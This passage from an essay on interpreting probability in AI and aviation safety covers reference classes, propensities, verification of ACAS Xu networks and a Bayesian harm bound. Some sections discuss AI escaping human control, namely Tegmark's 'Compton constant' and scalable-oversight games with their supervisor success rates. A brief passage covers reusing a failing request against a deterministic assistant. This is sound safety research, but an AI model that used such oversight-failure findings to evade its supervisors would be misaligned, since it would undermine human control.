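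American bomb designers did make a serious error of this kind a few years later. According to a caption in a reprint of Bethe's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), they expected the Castle Bravo test of 1954 to yield six megatons, but it yielded fifteen. They had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not react. An error by the same factor of 2.5 in the 1946 report's balance of losses and gains would have exceeded its margin of 1.6. The atmosphere would still have been safe, because no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. Even so, a 3-in-1,000 chance of a flaw does not look too high.

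Bethe's reply to Dudley is therefore right about the chance of ignition, but it does not show that a credence of three in a million was unreasonable in 1945, because people can reasonably be unsure about something that is in fact impossible. In March 1946, when the Navy was preparing to explode bombs at sea, Bethe (1946) had himself called public concern about a chain reaction in air or water "very well taken" and said it needed detailed examination.

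### Which series does a release belong to?

Häggström compares OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023 to the physicists' decision to explode the Trinity bomb. Before the release, OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that the risks needed further research.

Later bomb tests repeated the Trinity experiment, since the nitrogen in the air had not changed, but releasing an AI system changes the conditions for the next release. Even an identical system released a year later would face different conditions. After the first release, people learn how to use and misuse the system, rivals copy it, companies strengthen their defences, and some of its output ends up in the training data of later models.

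A frequentist who wants a probability for one release must still place it in a series. For example, a company might be about to release a new model to the public, and a regulator might want the probability that the model will cause a serious incident within a year. All the counts in this table are invented.

| Series | Cases | With a serious incident | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI models that anyone has released | 20,000 | 4 | 1 in 5,000 |
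| Models that were among the most capable when released | 50 | 2 | 1 in 25 |
| The same company's earlier models | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial releases of this model to single customers | 20 | 1 | 1 in 20 |
| Years with models of this kind in public use | 4 | 1 | 1 in 4 |
| Simulated copies of the world | 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 in 50,000 |

The model belongs to the first series, but so do thousands of spam filters and translation programs. The second series is more relevant, although each of its 50 models was new in some respect. The company would prefer the third, but eight clean releases show with 95 per cent confidence only that the frequency is below 31 per cent. The company has fixed whatever caused the incident in the trial releases, so the twentieth trial did not repeat the first. Four years are too few to estimate a frequency from, and the frequency in the last row depends on who wrote the simulation.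 The highest frequency is 12,500 times the lowest nonzero one.

This is the *reference class problem*. In 1866 the logician John Venn pointed out that everything has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, each of which can have a different frequency. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That helps an insurer with millions of customers, but for a new AI model the classes with reliable statistics are too broad to be relevant. The advice also fails when two classes overlap. If none of the company's models has caused an incident but one in ten models that can send emails has, the two frequencies do not determine the risk from the company's first model that can send emails.

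Natural events can sometimes stand in for a missing series of trials. In 1999 physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York examined the fear that a new particle collider might create a form of matter that would consume the earth. They noted that cosmic rays had been striking the moon for billions of years without destroying it. AI Impacts reports that this gave upper limits on the risk ranging from one in 100,000 to two in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. Even with such a long record, the limits varied by a factor of 500,000, partly because the physicists had to decide how closely a collision on the moon resembles one in the collider. The release of an AI system has no comparable natural record.

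### A limit in an endless series

Frequency theorists answered with the hypothetical frequency. As Alan Hájek defines it in *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism* (2009), an attribute A has probability p in a reference class B if and only if the share of B's with A would converge to p in an infinite sequence of B's.

Let h(n) be the number of harmful releases among the first n AI releases. The relative frequency of harmful releases is h(n)/n. It has the limit p if, for every margin, however small, there is a point in the series after which h(n)/n always stays within that margin of p.

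Venn had already tied probability to long series whose members are irregular individually but regular in aggregate. Reichenbach and Richard von Mises developed this idea into a theory of probability as the limit of relative frequency. Von Mises also required the series to be random, meaning that selecting members by a rule that ignores their outcomes, such as taking every second one, doesn't change the limit. If harmful and safe releases strictly alternate, the frequency of harm has a limit of one half, but the series isn't random, because taking every second release can select only the safe ones.

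Von Mises held that a death rate belongs to a large class, such as all insured men of a certain age. He concluded that the probability of death for one particular man "has no meaning at all for us", though many later users of frequencies have ignored this. By that standard, the aircraft limit makes sense because it concerns a fleet, but Compton's figure and a certificate for a single AI release are meaningless. Reichenbach was more lenient and let people apply a class's frequency to one of its members as a kind of bet, provided they remembered that the number belonged to the class.

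### Hájek's objections

One of the strongest arguments against the definition from Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, is that no fact determines what the endless series would be like. An endless run of AI releases would need endless time, companies and customers, so it would take place in a world very unlike this one. Even with the set-up fixed, if the outcomes are a matter of chance, any sequence could occur, including harm every time. A frequentist may answer that the share would almost certainly settle at the right value, but "almost certainly" refers to a probability, which the definition was supposed to explain. This objection does not apply to Trinity, since every repetition would have ended the same way.

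Listing the same outcomes in a different order can also change the limit. Suppose harmful and safe releases alternate forever, so that the limiting frequency of harm is one half. If we then list the first harmful release, followed by the first two safe ones, and repeat this pattern with the releases that remain, the limit becomes one third. Every release still appears exactly once, because neither kind runs out. A frequentist can insist on listing releases in a single world in the order they happen. But imagined copies of the world have no order, so the definition gives no particular number for them.

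A limit also implies nothing definite about any finite part of the series. Suppose that releases number 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are harmful and all others are safe. The share of harmful releases approaches zero, so on this definition the probability of harm is zero, even though the first release is harmful and harmful releases keep occurring. A regulator deciding about one release needs a further rule, such as Lewis's Principal Principle, to get from the limit to an expectation.

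Even Pruss (2012), who wants to save the view, grants in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments* that fourteen of the fifteen arguments are strong against the standard version.

Hájek argued in 2007 that each of the other theories of probability also faces the reference class problem in some form. A propensity belongs to a set-up, and someone has to say which details it includes. An objective Bayesian has to say which evidence counts, because the right credence in harm given the company's record differs from the right credence given the model's abilities. Someone who believes in purely personal credences can avoid the problem by accepting any consistent opinion, but then has no advice to give a regulator.

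He proposes to treat *conditional* probabilities as basic. On this view, there may be a definite probability of harm given that a model of a certain kind goes to certain users with certain safeguards, but no unconditional probability of harm. A certificate would then have to list its conditions, which would be an improvement. The regulator would still have to choose those conditions, and a condition that described the new model completely would again produce a class with one member.

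### Two defences

Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, argues that Hájek takes the endless series too literally. Scientists often use a limit to describe something finite. A sphere of radius r has a ratio of surface to volume of 3/r, which approaches zero as the sphere grows. Zero is a good approximation of the ratio for a very large sphere, though no sphere is infinite. Steeger thinks a probability is likewise an approximate description of a roughly stable frequency in an actual, finite series. Reordering such a series doesn't change the frequency, since 3 harmful releases out of 100 are 3 per cent in any order. This account also doesn't require anyone to know what would happen in an endless world.

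This is a good defence of the failure rate of a diesel generator, but it does little to support a probability for a single release, because it needs a roughly stable frequency to approximate. Steeger accepts this restriction and wants to explain only the objective probabilities in science.

Another defence replaces the imagined copies of the world with simulated ones, like the simulated years on the grid. Hájek's three objections are then much weaker, because the number of runs is finite, their order does not matter, and the program determines what varies between them. Similarly, one can calculate a probability over many training runs of the same system.

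The frequency then depends on the inputs. Physicists in 1945 could in principle have simulated a million Trinity tests, drawing a different value in each run for how readily nitrogen fuses, which they did not know. If the air had ignited in three runs, three in a million would have been a real frequency among the simulations, but the fires would have come from values that nature does not have. The physicists would have set how often the program drew those values according to how plausible they found them, so the count would have expressed their credence. A certificate based on simulated worlds also expresses credence wherever its inputs are unknown constants, whereas an input such as the weather does vary and has a recorded frequency.

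### Estimates of extinction from AI

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, apply the reference class problem to human extinction. They argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar cases or a well-tested theory. Insurers have such a record, and the Manhattan Project had at least part of such a theory. We have neither for extinction by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published estimates as personal judgements that look more precise than they are.

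Good forecasters cannot easily supply a reliable probability, because nobody can check their skill on events that are very rare or have never happened. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median forecaster with an outstanding record put it at 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones.

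Forecasters have replied that people state an opinion more clearly with a number than with "possible" or "unlikely", and that they can reason about events that have no obvious reference class. Another reply is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary either.

It is also disputable that advanced AI has no reference class. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried several and found that they gave starting probabilities for extinction by 2070 from one in 10,000 to one in 6. There are therefore too many classes, and a government has no clear way to choose among them. This spread, a factor of more than 1,600, supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about any single estimate, but it does not support ignoring the risk, since even the lowest figure is about 33 times Compton's limit. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that someone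 still had to judge which classes resemble advanced AI, and that a sceptic would have chosen others.

These estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm as millions of people discovered odds of 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes far more. Such figures often refer to different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

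Häggström agrees that no reliable probabilities exist for releases of new models, but concludes that developers should have to show that the risk is small. He also warns against applying a limit to each release separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he might accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction for the benefits of AI. If every new model carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly below one half. A possible flaw in the whole approach to building AI would instead be a single risk shared by all the releases, like the possible flaw in the grid software.

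### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, called on AI companies to do what Compton had described. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark and three students want developers to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* gives Tegmark's own figure as 90 per cent. He said it was "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", and hopes a calculation shared by several companies will create political pressure for common safety rules.

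The definition at least names one event, which many estimates of doom do not. But the word "constant" is misleading, because the value would change with the system, its safeguards and the people in charge of it. Compton also had a limit to compare his figure with, and without one a company cannot use a probability of losing control to decide when to stop. The physicists could base their answer on the behaviour of nuclei and radiation, whereas AI researchers have no agreed method for such a calculation.

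Tegmark's group studied games in which a weaker AI model supervises a stronger one. They measured how the supervisor's success depended on the skill of both sides, then extrapolated to larger gaps in skill. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), they estimated that for one fixed gap in general ability the supervisor would succeed 52 per cent of the time in a debate but only 9 per cent of the time in a war game. These estimates rest on frequencies that anyone can check by playing the games again. To get a Compton constant from them, someone has to decide which game a real loss of control would resemble, and choosing the war game over the debate is enough to raise the constant from 48 to 91 per cent.

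## A fixed neural network in a simulated airspace

Two AI models can play the same oversight game twice and get different results. By contrast, an experimental neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, always gives the same output for the same input, at least on the same hardware. Engineers still estimate a probability that a drone using it will come dangerously close to another aircraft. That probability must come from outside the network, since nothing in the network is random.

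### What verification proved about the networks

ACAS Xu determines whether a drone should turn when another aircraft, the *intruder*, comes near. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation beforehand and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce an early version of the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The drone follows the option with the lowest score.

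*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of these networks when other methods could only handle networks about a tenth of the size. Each network has 300 internal nodes, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we knew which case applied at each node, the network would reduce to linear equations that standard methods can solve, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The Reluplex program searches for an input that violates a given property, and considers a node's two cases separately only when it has to. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the range, including those nobody has tested.

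The researchers checked ten properties and proved, for instance, that 42 of the networks never advise "no turn" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Another property, about slow and distant intruders, held for 41 networks, but the program ran out of time on the other four. The program also found an input on which one network's advice disagreed with the table. It used rounded arithmetic, so these results were not fully guaranteed.

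The 41 proofs about distant intruders took an average of 2.7 hours each, but verification has since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes an annual contest that still uses ACAS Xu as a test problem and gives programs about two minutes per property.

But each of these proofs covers a single piece of advice, and a drone gets new advice every second. Whether it avoids the intruder also depends on how both aircraft move between updates. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) included that movement and verified two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu.

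Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to do the same for the 45 networks. They made the system's task easy by assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their program worked backwards from near collisions to see whether any could develop from a safe distance, and usually found one in less than a minute. In one case the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. They could prove safety only for a version that rounds its inputs, and only for limited ranges of speed, such as when the drone flew at 1,000 feet per second or more.

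### Where the collision probability comes from

Bak and Tran showed that dangerous encounters exist, but not how often a drone will have one. To estimate that, engineers need an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near each other. Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built such models for testing ACAS X. The data came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). One part of each model draws a starting situation, accounting for patterns such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. Another part moves both aircraft forward step by step. Engineers simulate many encounters and count the near collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They estimate that fewer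 than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

The encounter model therefore has the same role as the world model in the grid certificate. When there are too few recorded tracks for a new type of aircraft, modellers have to rely on expert knowledge. A model built for one purpose may also be wrong for another. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters chosen to trigger collision avoidance may not suit tests of a system that keeps aircraft further apart.

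The rate of near collisions depends heavily on the choice of encounters. Bak and Tran also ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average, or one in 88,000 encounters. When they started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, or one in 21 million. An earlier study with more realistic encounters and imperfect sensors found about one in 10,000.

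An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the networks fail only when a fast intruder comes up behind a slow drone. The table gives the probability of such an encounter under two models, one for open country and one for the area around an airport.

| | Open country | Near an airport |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder is fast | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| It comes from behind, if it is fast | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
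| The drone is slow, if both are true | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| **All three** | **1 in a million** | **1 in 10,000** |

The networks and their failing inputs are the same in both columns, so the probability can't be a property of the networks alone. If the operator moves 1 per cent of the drone's encounters from open country to the airport, the overall probability almost doubles, to 1.99 in a million. Building a new airport could therefore make a certificate based on the first column false.

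Real accident rates differ by even more. Katz, Moss and colleagues report about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight-hours for large jets worldwide, and one per 4 million for private and other general aviation in the United States, a rate about 160 times as high. Part of the difference arises because few small planes carry collision-avoidance systems.

Two modellers can disagree about a single airspace, even though the number has so far seemed to be a property of the networks and the airspace together. Suppose they both have records of 10,000 encounters over open country. The drone was slow in 100 of them, and the intruder was fast in 100, including one in which it came from behind. One modeller assumes that the drone's speed is unrelated to the intruder's, and estimates the chance of a fast intruder approaching a slow drone from behind at one in a million. The other thinks drones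 always slow down when something fast approaches from behind, and estimates it at one in 10,000. The records contain only one encounter with a fast intruder from behind, so the hundredfold difference comes almost entirely from the modellers' assumptions.

The airspace presumably has some real pattern that makes one of the modellers closer to the truth. The estimate is then a modeller's belief about a property of the networks and the airspace. For very rare combinations, though, the estimate may depend much more on the modeller's judgment than on the radar data.

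A verifier's result still depends on the assumed distribution of inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network satisfies a property, assuming that its inputs follow a bell curve. For one network, the probability lay between 92.3 and 97.2 per cent. The guarantee covers the calculation but not the assumed bell curve, and the gap between the limits is 4.9 percentage points, almost 50,000 times one in a million.

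### The tendency of a set-up

A probability that depends on both the networks and the airspace fits Popper's idea of propensity. Popper first supported the frequency view but gave it up because of an example with dice. Suppose someone throws a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, and occasionally throws a fair die in between. In a long enough series, a quarter of all throws will be sixes, yet the probability of a six on one of the few fair throws is one sixth. Popper concluded that a probability depends on the conditions that produce the outcome, whatever series the outcome belongs to. In the same way, the frequency of harm over a million flights with the old version of the networks doesn't determine the risk on two flights with a new version.

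For Popper, those conditions include the whole arrangement, so a die has no propensity on its own. Similarly, the effect of a collision avoidance system depends on what the other aircraft carries. Katz, Moss and colleagues cite an estimate that the older system on today's airliners cuts the risk of collision by a factor of 8 if one aircraft has it, and by a factor of 62 if both have it and follow its advice.

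The philosopher Donald Gillies developed a *long-run* version of the theory, in which a propensity is a tendency of repeatable conditions to produce roughly a certain frequency over a long series of repetitions. Gillies treats the probability as a feature of the conditions, whereas von Mises defined it as the limit of an endless series. Finite records can count against a claim about this probability. For example, if the drone's risk of a near collision were one in 10,000 per encounter, it would get through 30,000 encounters without one only 5 per cent of the time. A tester who sees such a record can reject the claim, at some risk of error.

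Gillies's theory gives no objective probability for a particular flight. Next Tuesday's flight repeats both the conditions "drone flight near an airport" and the conditions "drone flight in fog", which may produce different frequencies. This is the reference class problem again, and Gillies accepts that probabilities of single events are partly a matter of personal judgment.

On *single-case* theories, next Tuesday's flight has its own propensity. In later work Popper tied it to the complete physical situation at that moment, and David Miller took this to mean the state of the whole universe. James Fetzer included only the conditions that causally affect the outcome. Neither version requires a reference class, but nobody can repeat the complete situation to measure the propensity by counting. More seriously, if the drone's networks, the aircraft and the weather all follow fixed laws, the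 complete situation already determines whether the drone will have a near collision, so the propensity can only be zero or one.

### Humphreys's paradox

Even if intermediate propensities exist, they may not obey the rules of probability. The standard example is a probability that runs backwards in time, such as that of an earlier fault given later harm. Suppose ice blocks a drone's sensor on one flight in 1,000. A near collision follows on one in 100 flights with a blocked sensor and on one in 100,000 flights with a clear one. A world model with these figures predicts the following for 100 million flights:

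| Sensor | Flights | Near collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Clear | 99,900,000 | 999 |

The probability that the sensor was blocked, given a near collision, is therefore 1,000 out of 1,999, or about 50 per cent. An accident investigator would find this figure useful, but a near collision has no tendency to put ice on a sensor ten minutes earlier. The tendency of ice to form is one in 1,000, whatever happens later in the flight.

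Paul Humphreys pointed out that this leads to a contradiction. If the propensity for ice given a near collision is one in 1,000, then only about two of the 1,999 near collisions should involve ice, but the forward calculation puts that number at 1,000. Humphreys concluded that propensities are real but don't follow the standard rules of probability.

Others, including Gillies and Miller, have tried to keep the standard rules. One reply is that the propensity belongs to the set-up before take-off, which tends to produce some flights with ice and a near collision, some with only one of them, and many with neither. The 50 per cent is then a ratio between two of these tendencies, and none of them runs backwards in time. This works well for Gillies's long-run propensities. If a propensity instead belongs to the situation at the moment of the near collision, it must be zero or one, because the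 ice has either formed by then or it hasn't. The 50 per cent can then only be the investigator's credence.

A yearly limit on harm concerns the probability of later events given earlier ones, so the paradox doesn't directly threaten it. But a world model also calculates the probability of earlier events given later ones, using the same rules, and someone who reads all these probabilities as tendencies will misread the backward ones.

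### Chance in a deterministic world

David Lewis thought that a world whose laws fix every event has no chances other than zero and one. Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, defended this view from what chance is supposed to do. For instance, chance should guide credence, and an event with a chance above zero should be possible. Suppose fixed laws already make it certain that a drone will have a near collision next Tuesday. Someone who knew the laws and the exact present state of the world could predict the near collision, and would be right to have a credence of 1. If its chance were one in a million, that person should instead be almost sure it won't happen. A safe flight would then have a chance above zero, but it isn't possible, because the laws allow only one future. Schaffer made similar arguments from the links between chance and time, causes, laws and the intrinsic features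 of an event.

If Lewis and Schaffer are right and the airspace is deterministic, the one-in-a-million figure is a frequency or a credence. Quantum mechanics may show that the real world isn't deterministic, but this doesn't help the engineers much, because nobody has calculated a drone's collision risk from quantum chances.

Yet scientists routinely use probabilities in deterministic theories. *Determinism and chance from a Humean perspective* (Frigg and Hoefer, 2010) gives the example of a gas confined to one half of a container. Classical physics assigns a probability to the gas spreading into the other half, even though it treats the motion of every molecule as determined. Several theories try to explain how such a probability could be objective.

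#### Poincaré's wheel

Around 1900 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré showed how a deterministic wheel can produce stable probabilities. A wheel might have 36 sectors of 10 degrees each, alternately red and black. The strength of the push determines how far the wheel turns, and therefore which color stops at the pointer. No one can push the wheel precisely enough to choose the color, so the distance varies from spin to spin.

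Draw a curve that shows how likely each distance is, and suppose it rises to a single peak and then falls. Each red sector has a black one right after it. Because the curve hardly changes over 10 degrees, the two are almost equally likely. On the way up to the peak, each sector is slightly more likely than the one before, but these small differences can't add up to more than the width of a sector times the height of the peak. The same is true on the way down. Hence

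|P(red) − ½| ≤ sector width × peak height.

If no single degree has a probability above one in 720, as when the spins are spread evenly over two full turns, the probability of red is within 10/720, or 1.4 percentage points, of a half. With sectors one degree wide, it is within 0.14 points. The result is nearly the same whether a child or a weightlifter does the spinning. Poincaré's approach became known as the *method of arbitrary functions* because almost any smooth curve gives nearly the same result.

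"Almost any" excludes someone skilled enough to stop the wheel within five degrees of a chosen spot. Critics also object that the method needs a probability curve for the pushes before it can give a probability for red. The method explains why the curve's exact shape doesn't matter, but not what the curve describes.

Wayne Myrvold, a philosopher of physics, answered this in *Beyond Chance and Credence* (2021) by treating the curve as a credence about the push. Reasonable people may start with quite different credences about the push, but none of them can predict it precisely enough to favour red, so the wheel's motion brings all their credences in red close to a half. Myrvold calls the result an *epistemic chance*. It depends partly on what people can reasonably believe and partly on physics, since a different wheel would not bring their opinions together. Someone who gives red a probability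 of 90 per cent is mistaken about the wheel, even if the next spin lands on red.

Bak and Tran found that ACAS Xu's failing encounters are bunched together. The method would work if they were instead spread evenly among encounters of every kind, like very thin sectors, because any smooth encounter model would then give about the same probability. In Bak and Tran's simulations at constant altitude, the intruder in a near collision flew at 998 feet per second on average, and the drone at 133. The system is meant to work for intruders at up to 1,200 feet per second and drones at between 100 and 1,200, so these cases lie in one corner of its range. The probability depends on how often aircraft fly in that corner, and reasonable modellers who disagree about that will still disagree about the result. In Myrvold's terms, the drone doesn't have an epistemic chance of a near collision until better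 data lead the modellers to agree.

#### Chances from the best summary

Others have used Lewis's theory of laws against his own view of determinism. The theory says that the laws of nature are the statements in the summary of everything that ever happens that best balances simplicity against how much it tells us. The summary can include probabilities if they improve that balance. For example, "red comes up about half the time" is short and tells us a lot about roulette wheels, while a list of every spin would be accurate but too long to be useful.

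Barry Loewer proposed in 2001 that the best summary of a deterministic world contains the laws of motion, a statement that the universe began in a very orderly state, and an even spread of probability over the exact starting states that fit this description. Given the visible state of the world at some time, one could in principle use these to calculate the chance of anything, including a drone's near collision, though nobody could do the calculation in practice.

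Carl Hoefer's 2007 version is easier to use. It has separate chance rules for roulette wheels, coins, radioactive atoms and other things whose outcomes form a stable pattern, rather than beginning with the whole universe. There could be such a rule for encounters over open country. It could give a rare combination of speeds and directions a chance of one in a million even if it never occurs, provided the rules for speeds and directions fit the actual record well.

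Under both theories, the number is objective and modellers can get it wrong, but no hidden tendency is needed. But the whole record includes the future, so today's chance depends partly on encounters that haven't happened yet. Simplicity is also partly subjective. The two modellers who disagreed about slow drones might each have a simple rule that fits the few relevant encounters, and the theory may then give no basis for choosing between them.

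These theories also need an answer to Schaffer's perfectly informed observer. Loewer and Hoefer usually reply that a chance should guide only people without exact microscopic information, which no one has ever had. Similarly, Glynn argues in *Deterministic Chance* (2010) that the laws of sciences such as genetics contain probabilities even in a deterministic world, and that these probabilities function as chances.

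#### Chance at a higher level

List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, agree with Schaffer about a complete description of the world in terms of its exact states. They argue that chance can still exist in a coarser description. Their main example is a system whose state is a number s between 0 and 1. At each step the number changes by a fixed rule:

- if s is at most ½, it becomes 2s;
- if s is more than ½, it becomes 2 − 2s.

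Starting from 1/7, the system goes to 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, then back to 2/7, and so on. Nothing here is random. Suppose a coarser description records only whether the number is at most ½ (A) or larger (B). The same history becomes A, A, B, B, A, B.

Someone who knows only that the first letter was A knows that the number began between 0 and ½. The next letter is A if the number began below ¼ and B otherwise, and these two ranges are equally long. Each further letter halves the remaining range, which still splits equally between A and B. The next letter could therefore be either, however many letters one knows. The future is thus open in the coarse description, and List and Pivato assign each letter a chance of one half.

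They use this to separate chance from ignorance. If a probability becomes zero or one once we know the full history in the terms of a given description, it was only a credence. If it doesn't, it can be a real chance at that level. The probability of the next letter passes this test. They argue that Schaffer's observer mixes two levels by using exact states to judge an event in the coarse description.

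List and Pivato show convincingly that a coarse description can leave the future open even if an exact one does not. They have more trouble establishing the value of the chance. They call one half the most natural value because it treats A and B alike, but they acknowledge that the possible sequences of letters allow many other sets of chances. A drone encounter has no such symmetry. Described by speeds and angles alone, it may well have an open future, but an engineer can't work out from that whether the chance of a near collision is one in a million or one in 10,000. The engineer still needs a record of encounters, as Hoefer's theory would also require.

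The most useful lesson of these theories for a regulator is that a chance in a deterministic system depends on how one describes the system. A probability of one in a million per encounter, given only that the encounter takes place over open country, may be a chance in Hoefer's or List and Pivato's sense. That figure no longer applies if radar already shows a fast aircraft behind a slow drone.

### Randomness in running a model

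Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, many AI systems give different outputs when a user repeats the same request. Language models do so mainly because of *sampling*. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. Suppose an assistant has a one-in-a-million probability of giving a dangerous command in response to a certain request. This probability is a clear example of a propensity, because the software largely fixes it and anyone can check it by repeating the request many times.

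Even this draw is usually deterministic. The software computes its "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a *seed*, and in an otherwise fixed system the same seed gives the same answer. The formula works like Poincaré's wheel with extremely thin sectors, so almost any ordinary way of choosing seeds leads to the same frequencies.

Developers also use seeds in training, to set the network's starting values and the order of the data. Different seeds can produce networks with different faults. This randomness ends before a company releases the system. If one training run in 100 produces a dangerous fault, a company that releases a single network has either a faulty one or a sound one, and the 1 per cent chance does not accumulate from year to year.

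A language model can give different answers to the same request even when the software always picks the most probable word. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. This happens because of how computers round numbers. A computer that keeps only three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which it would round to 1,010. Changing the order of a sum can therefore change the result slightly, sometimes enough to make a different word the most probable.

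The order changes because servers process requests from several users together in a *batch*. Answers vary mainly because the load on the server changes, and the batch size with it, according to a passage from the study quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). The researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers then matched. Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34 per cent.

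The 80 answers look random to a user, who could not predict the next one from any record of earlier requests. An operator who knew the size of every batch could in principle predict them all. List and Pivato could say that there is chance at the user's level but none at the operator's, while Schaffer would attribute the apparent chance to the user's ignorance.

Rounding can even affect the ACAS Xu networks. Ladner and colleagues warn that an input very close to the boundary of a property may violate it on one computer and satisfy it on another, so they checked all reported violations with the same version of the software.

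Engineers can remove most of this variation by fixing the seeds and the order of calculation, but that doesn't make a system safe. If a sampled assistant gives a dangerous command once in a million tries, an attacker needs about a million tries to get it. A fixed assistant with the same average risk over all requests might give the command every time in response to one request in a million, and an attacker who finds that request can reuse it. Likewise, a drone that repeats one of Bak and Tran's failing encounters under exactly the same conditions will fail again.

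## The Bayesian harm bound of Bengio and colleagues

The two modellers of the drone's airspace had the same records, but their estimates differed a hundredfold. One can keep many such models, weigh them by how well they fit the data, and allow an action only if it is safe enough on even the most pessimistic plausible model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out what such a rule can guarantee in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, also co-wrote the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

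It describes a committee of wise people, each with a theory of the world that fits the available data. One of the theories is true, but nobody knows which. If the members average their estimates of a risk, the result may be too low, because the others can outweigh the member who is right. The highest estimate can't be lower than that member's, so anyone who acts on it will never underestimate the risk.

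In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, and for almost any action someone can invent a theory under which it would be disastrous. Bengio and colleagues therefore weight each theory by its posterior probability. They then work out how many of the less plausible theories one must consider to be fairly sure of including the true one.

Suppose the grid controller proposes to switch off a line for repairs, and its designers have given it three theories of how the grid will respond.

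| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of a blackout | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other lines take the load | 60% | 1 in a million | 0.6 in a million |
| The other lines sometimes overheat | 39.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 39.9 in a million |
| A hidden fault can trip every line | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 10 in a million |

The last column adds up to the weighted average, about 1 in 20,000. If the hidden fault is real, the highest estimate, 1 in 100, is correct and the average is about 200 times too low. But a controller that always used the highest estimate might never switch anything.

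### Data from an unchanging source

Proposition 3.3 in the paper covers the easier case, in which the observations are independent and come from a distribution that never changes. The true theory must be in the set, with a prior weight above zero, and no two theories may make identical predictions about the data. Call the true theory τ\*, the data so far Z, and the proposed action in its circumstances x. Let τ′ be the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, which in the table is the overheating theory. Then, once there are enough data,

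P(harm | x, τ\*, Z) ≤ P(harm | x, τ′, Z).

In words, harm is no more probable on the true theory than on this cautious one.

The proof uses a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob, which implies that under these conditions the posterior weight of the true theory approaches 1, so from some point on it exceeds the weight of every other theory. The cautious theory is defined so that its posterior weight times its harm probability is at least as large as the same product for the true theory. Once its weight is no larger than the true theory's, its harm probability must be at least as large.

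Applied to the table, the rule gives 1 in 10,000. If the hidden fault is real, that is still a hundred times too low, because the true theory does not yet have the largest weight. The rule works once enough data have accumulated, but the proposition provides no way to tell when that has happened. The assumption about the data is also unrealistic for a grid controller, because its own actions affect what its sensors record next.

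### Data that depend on the past

Proposition 4.5 allows the observations to depend on one another and on the agent's actions. The result now holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, instead of with certainty. But it holds at every moment from the start, and for every action.

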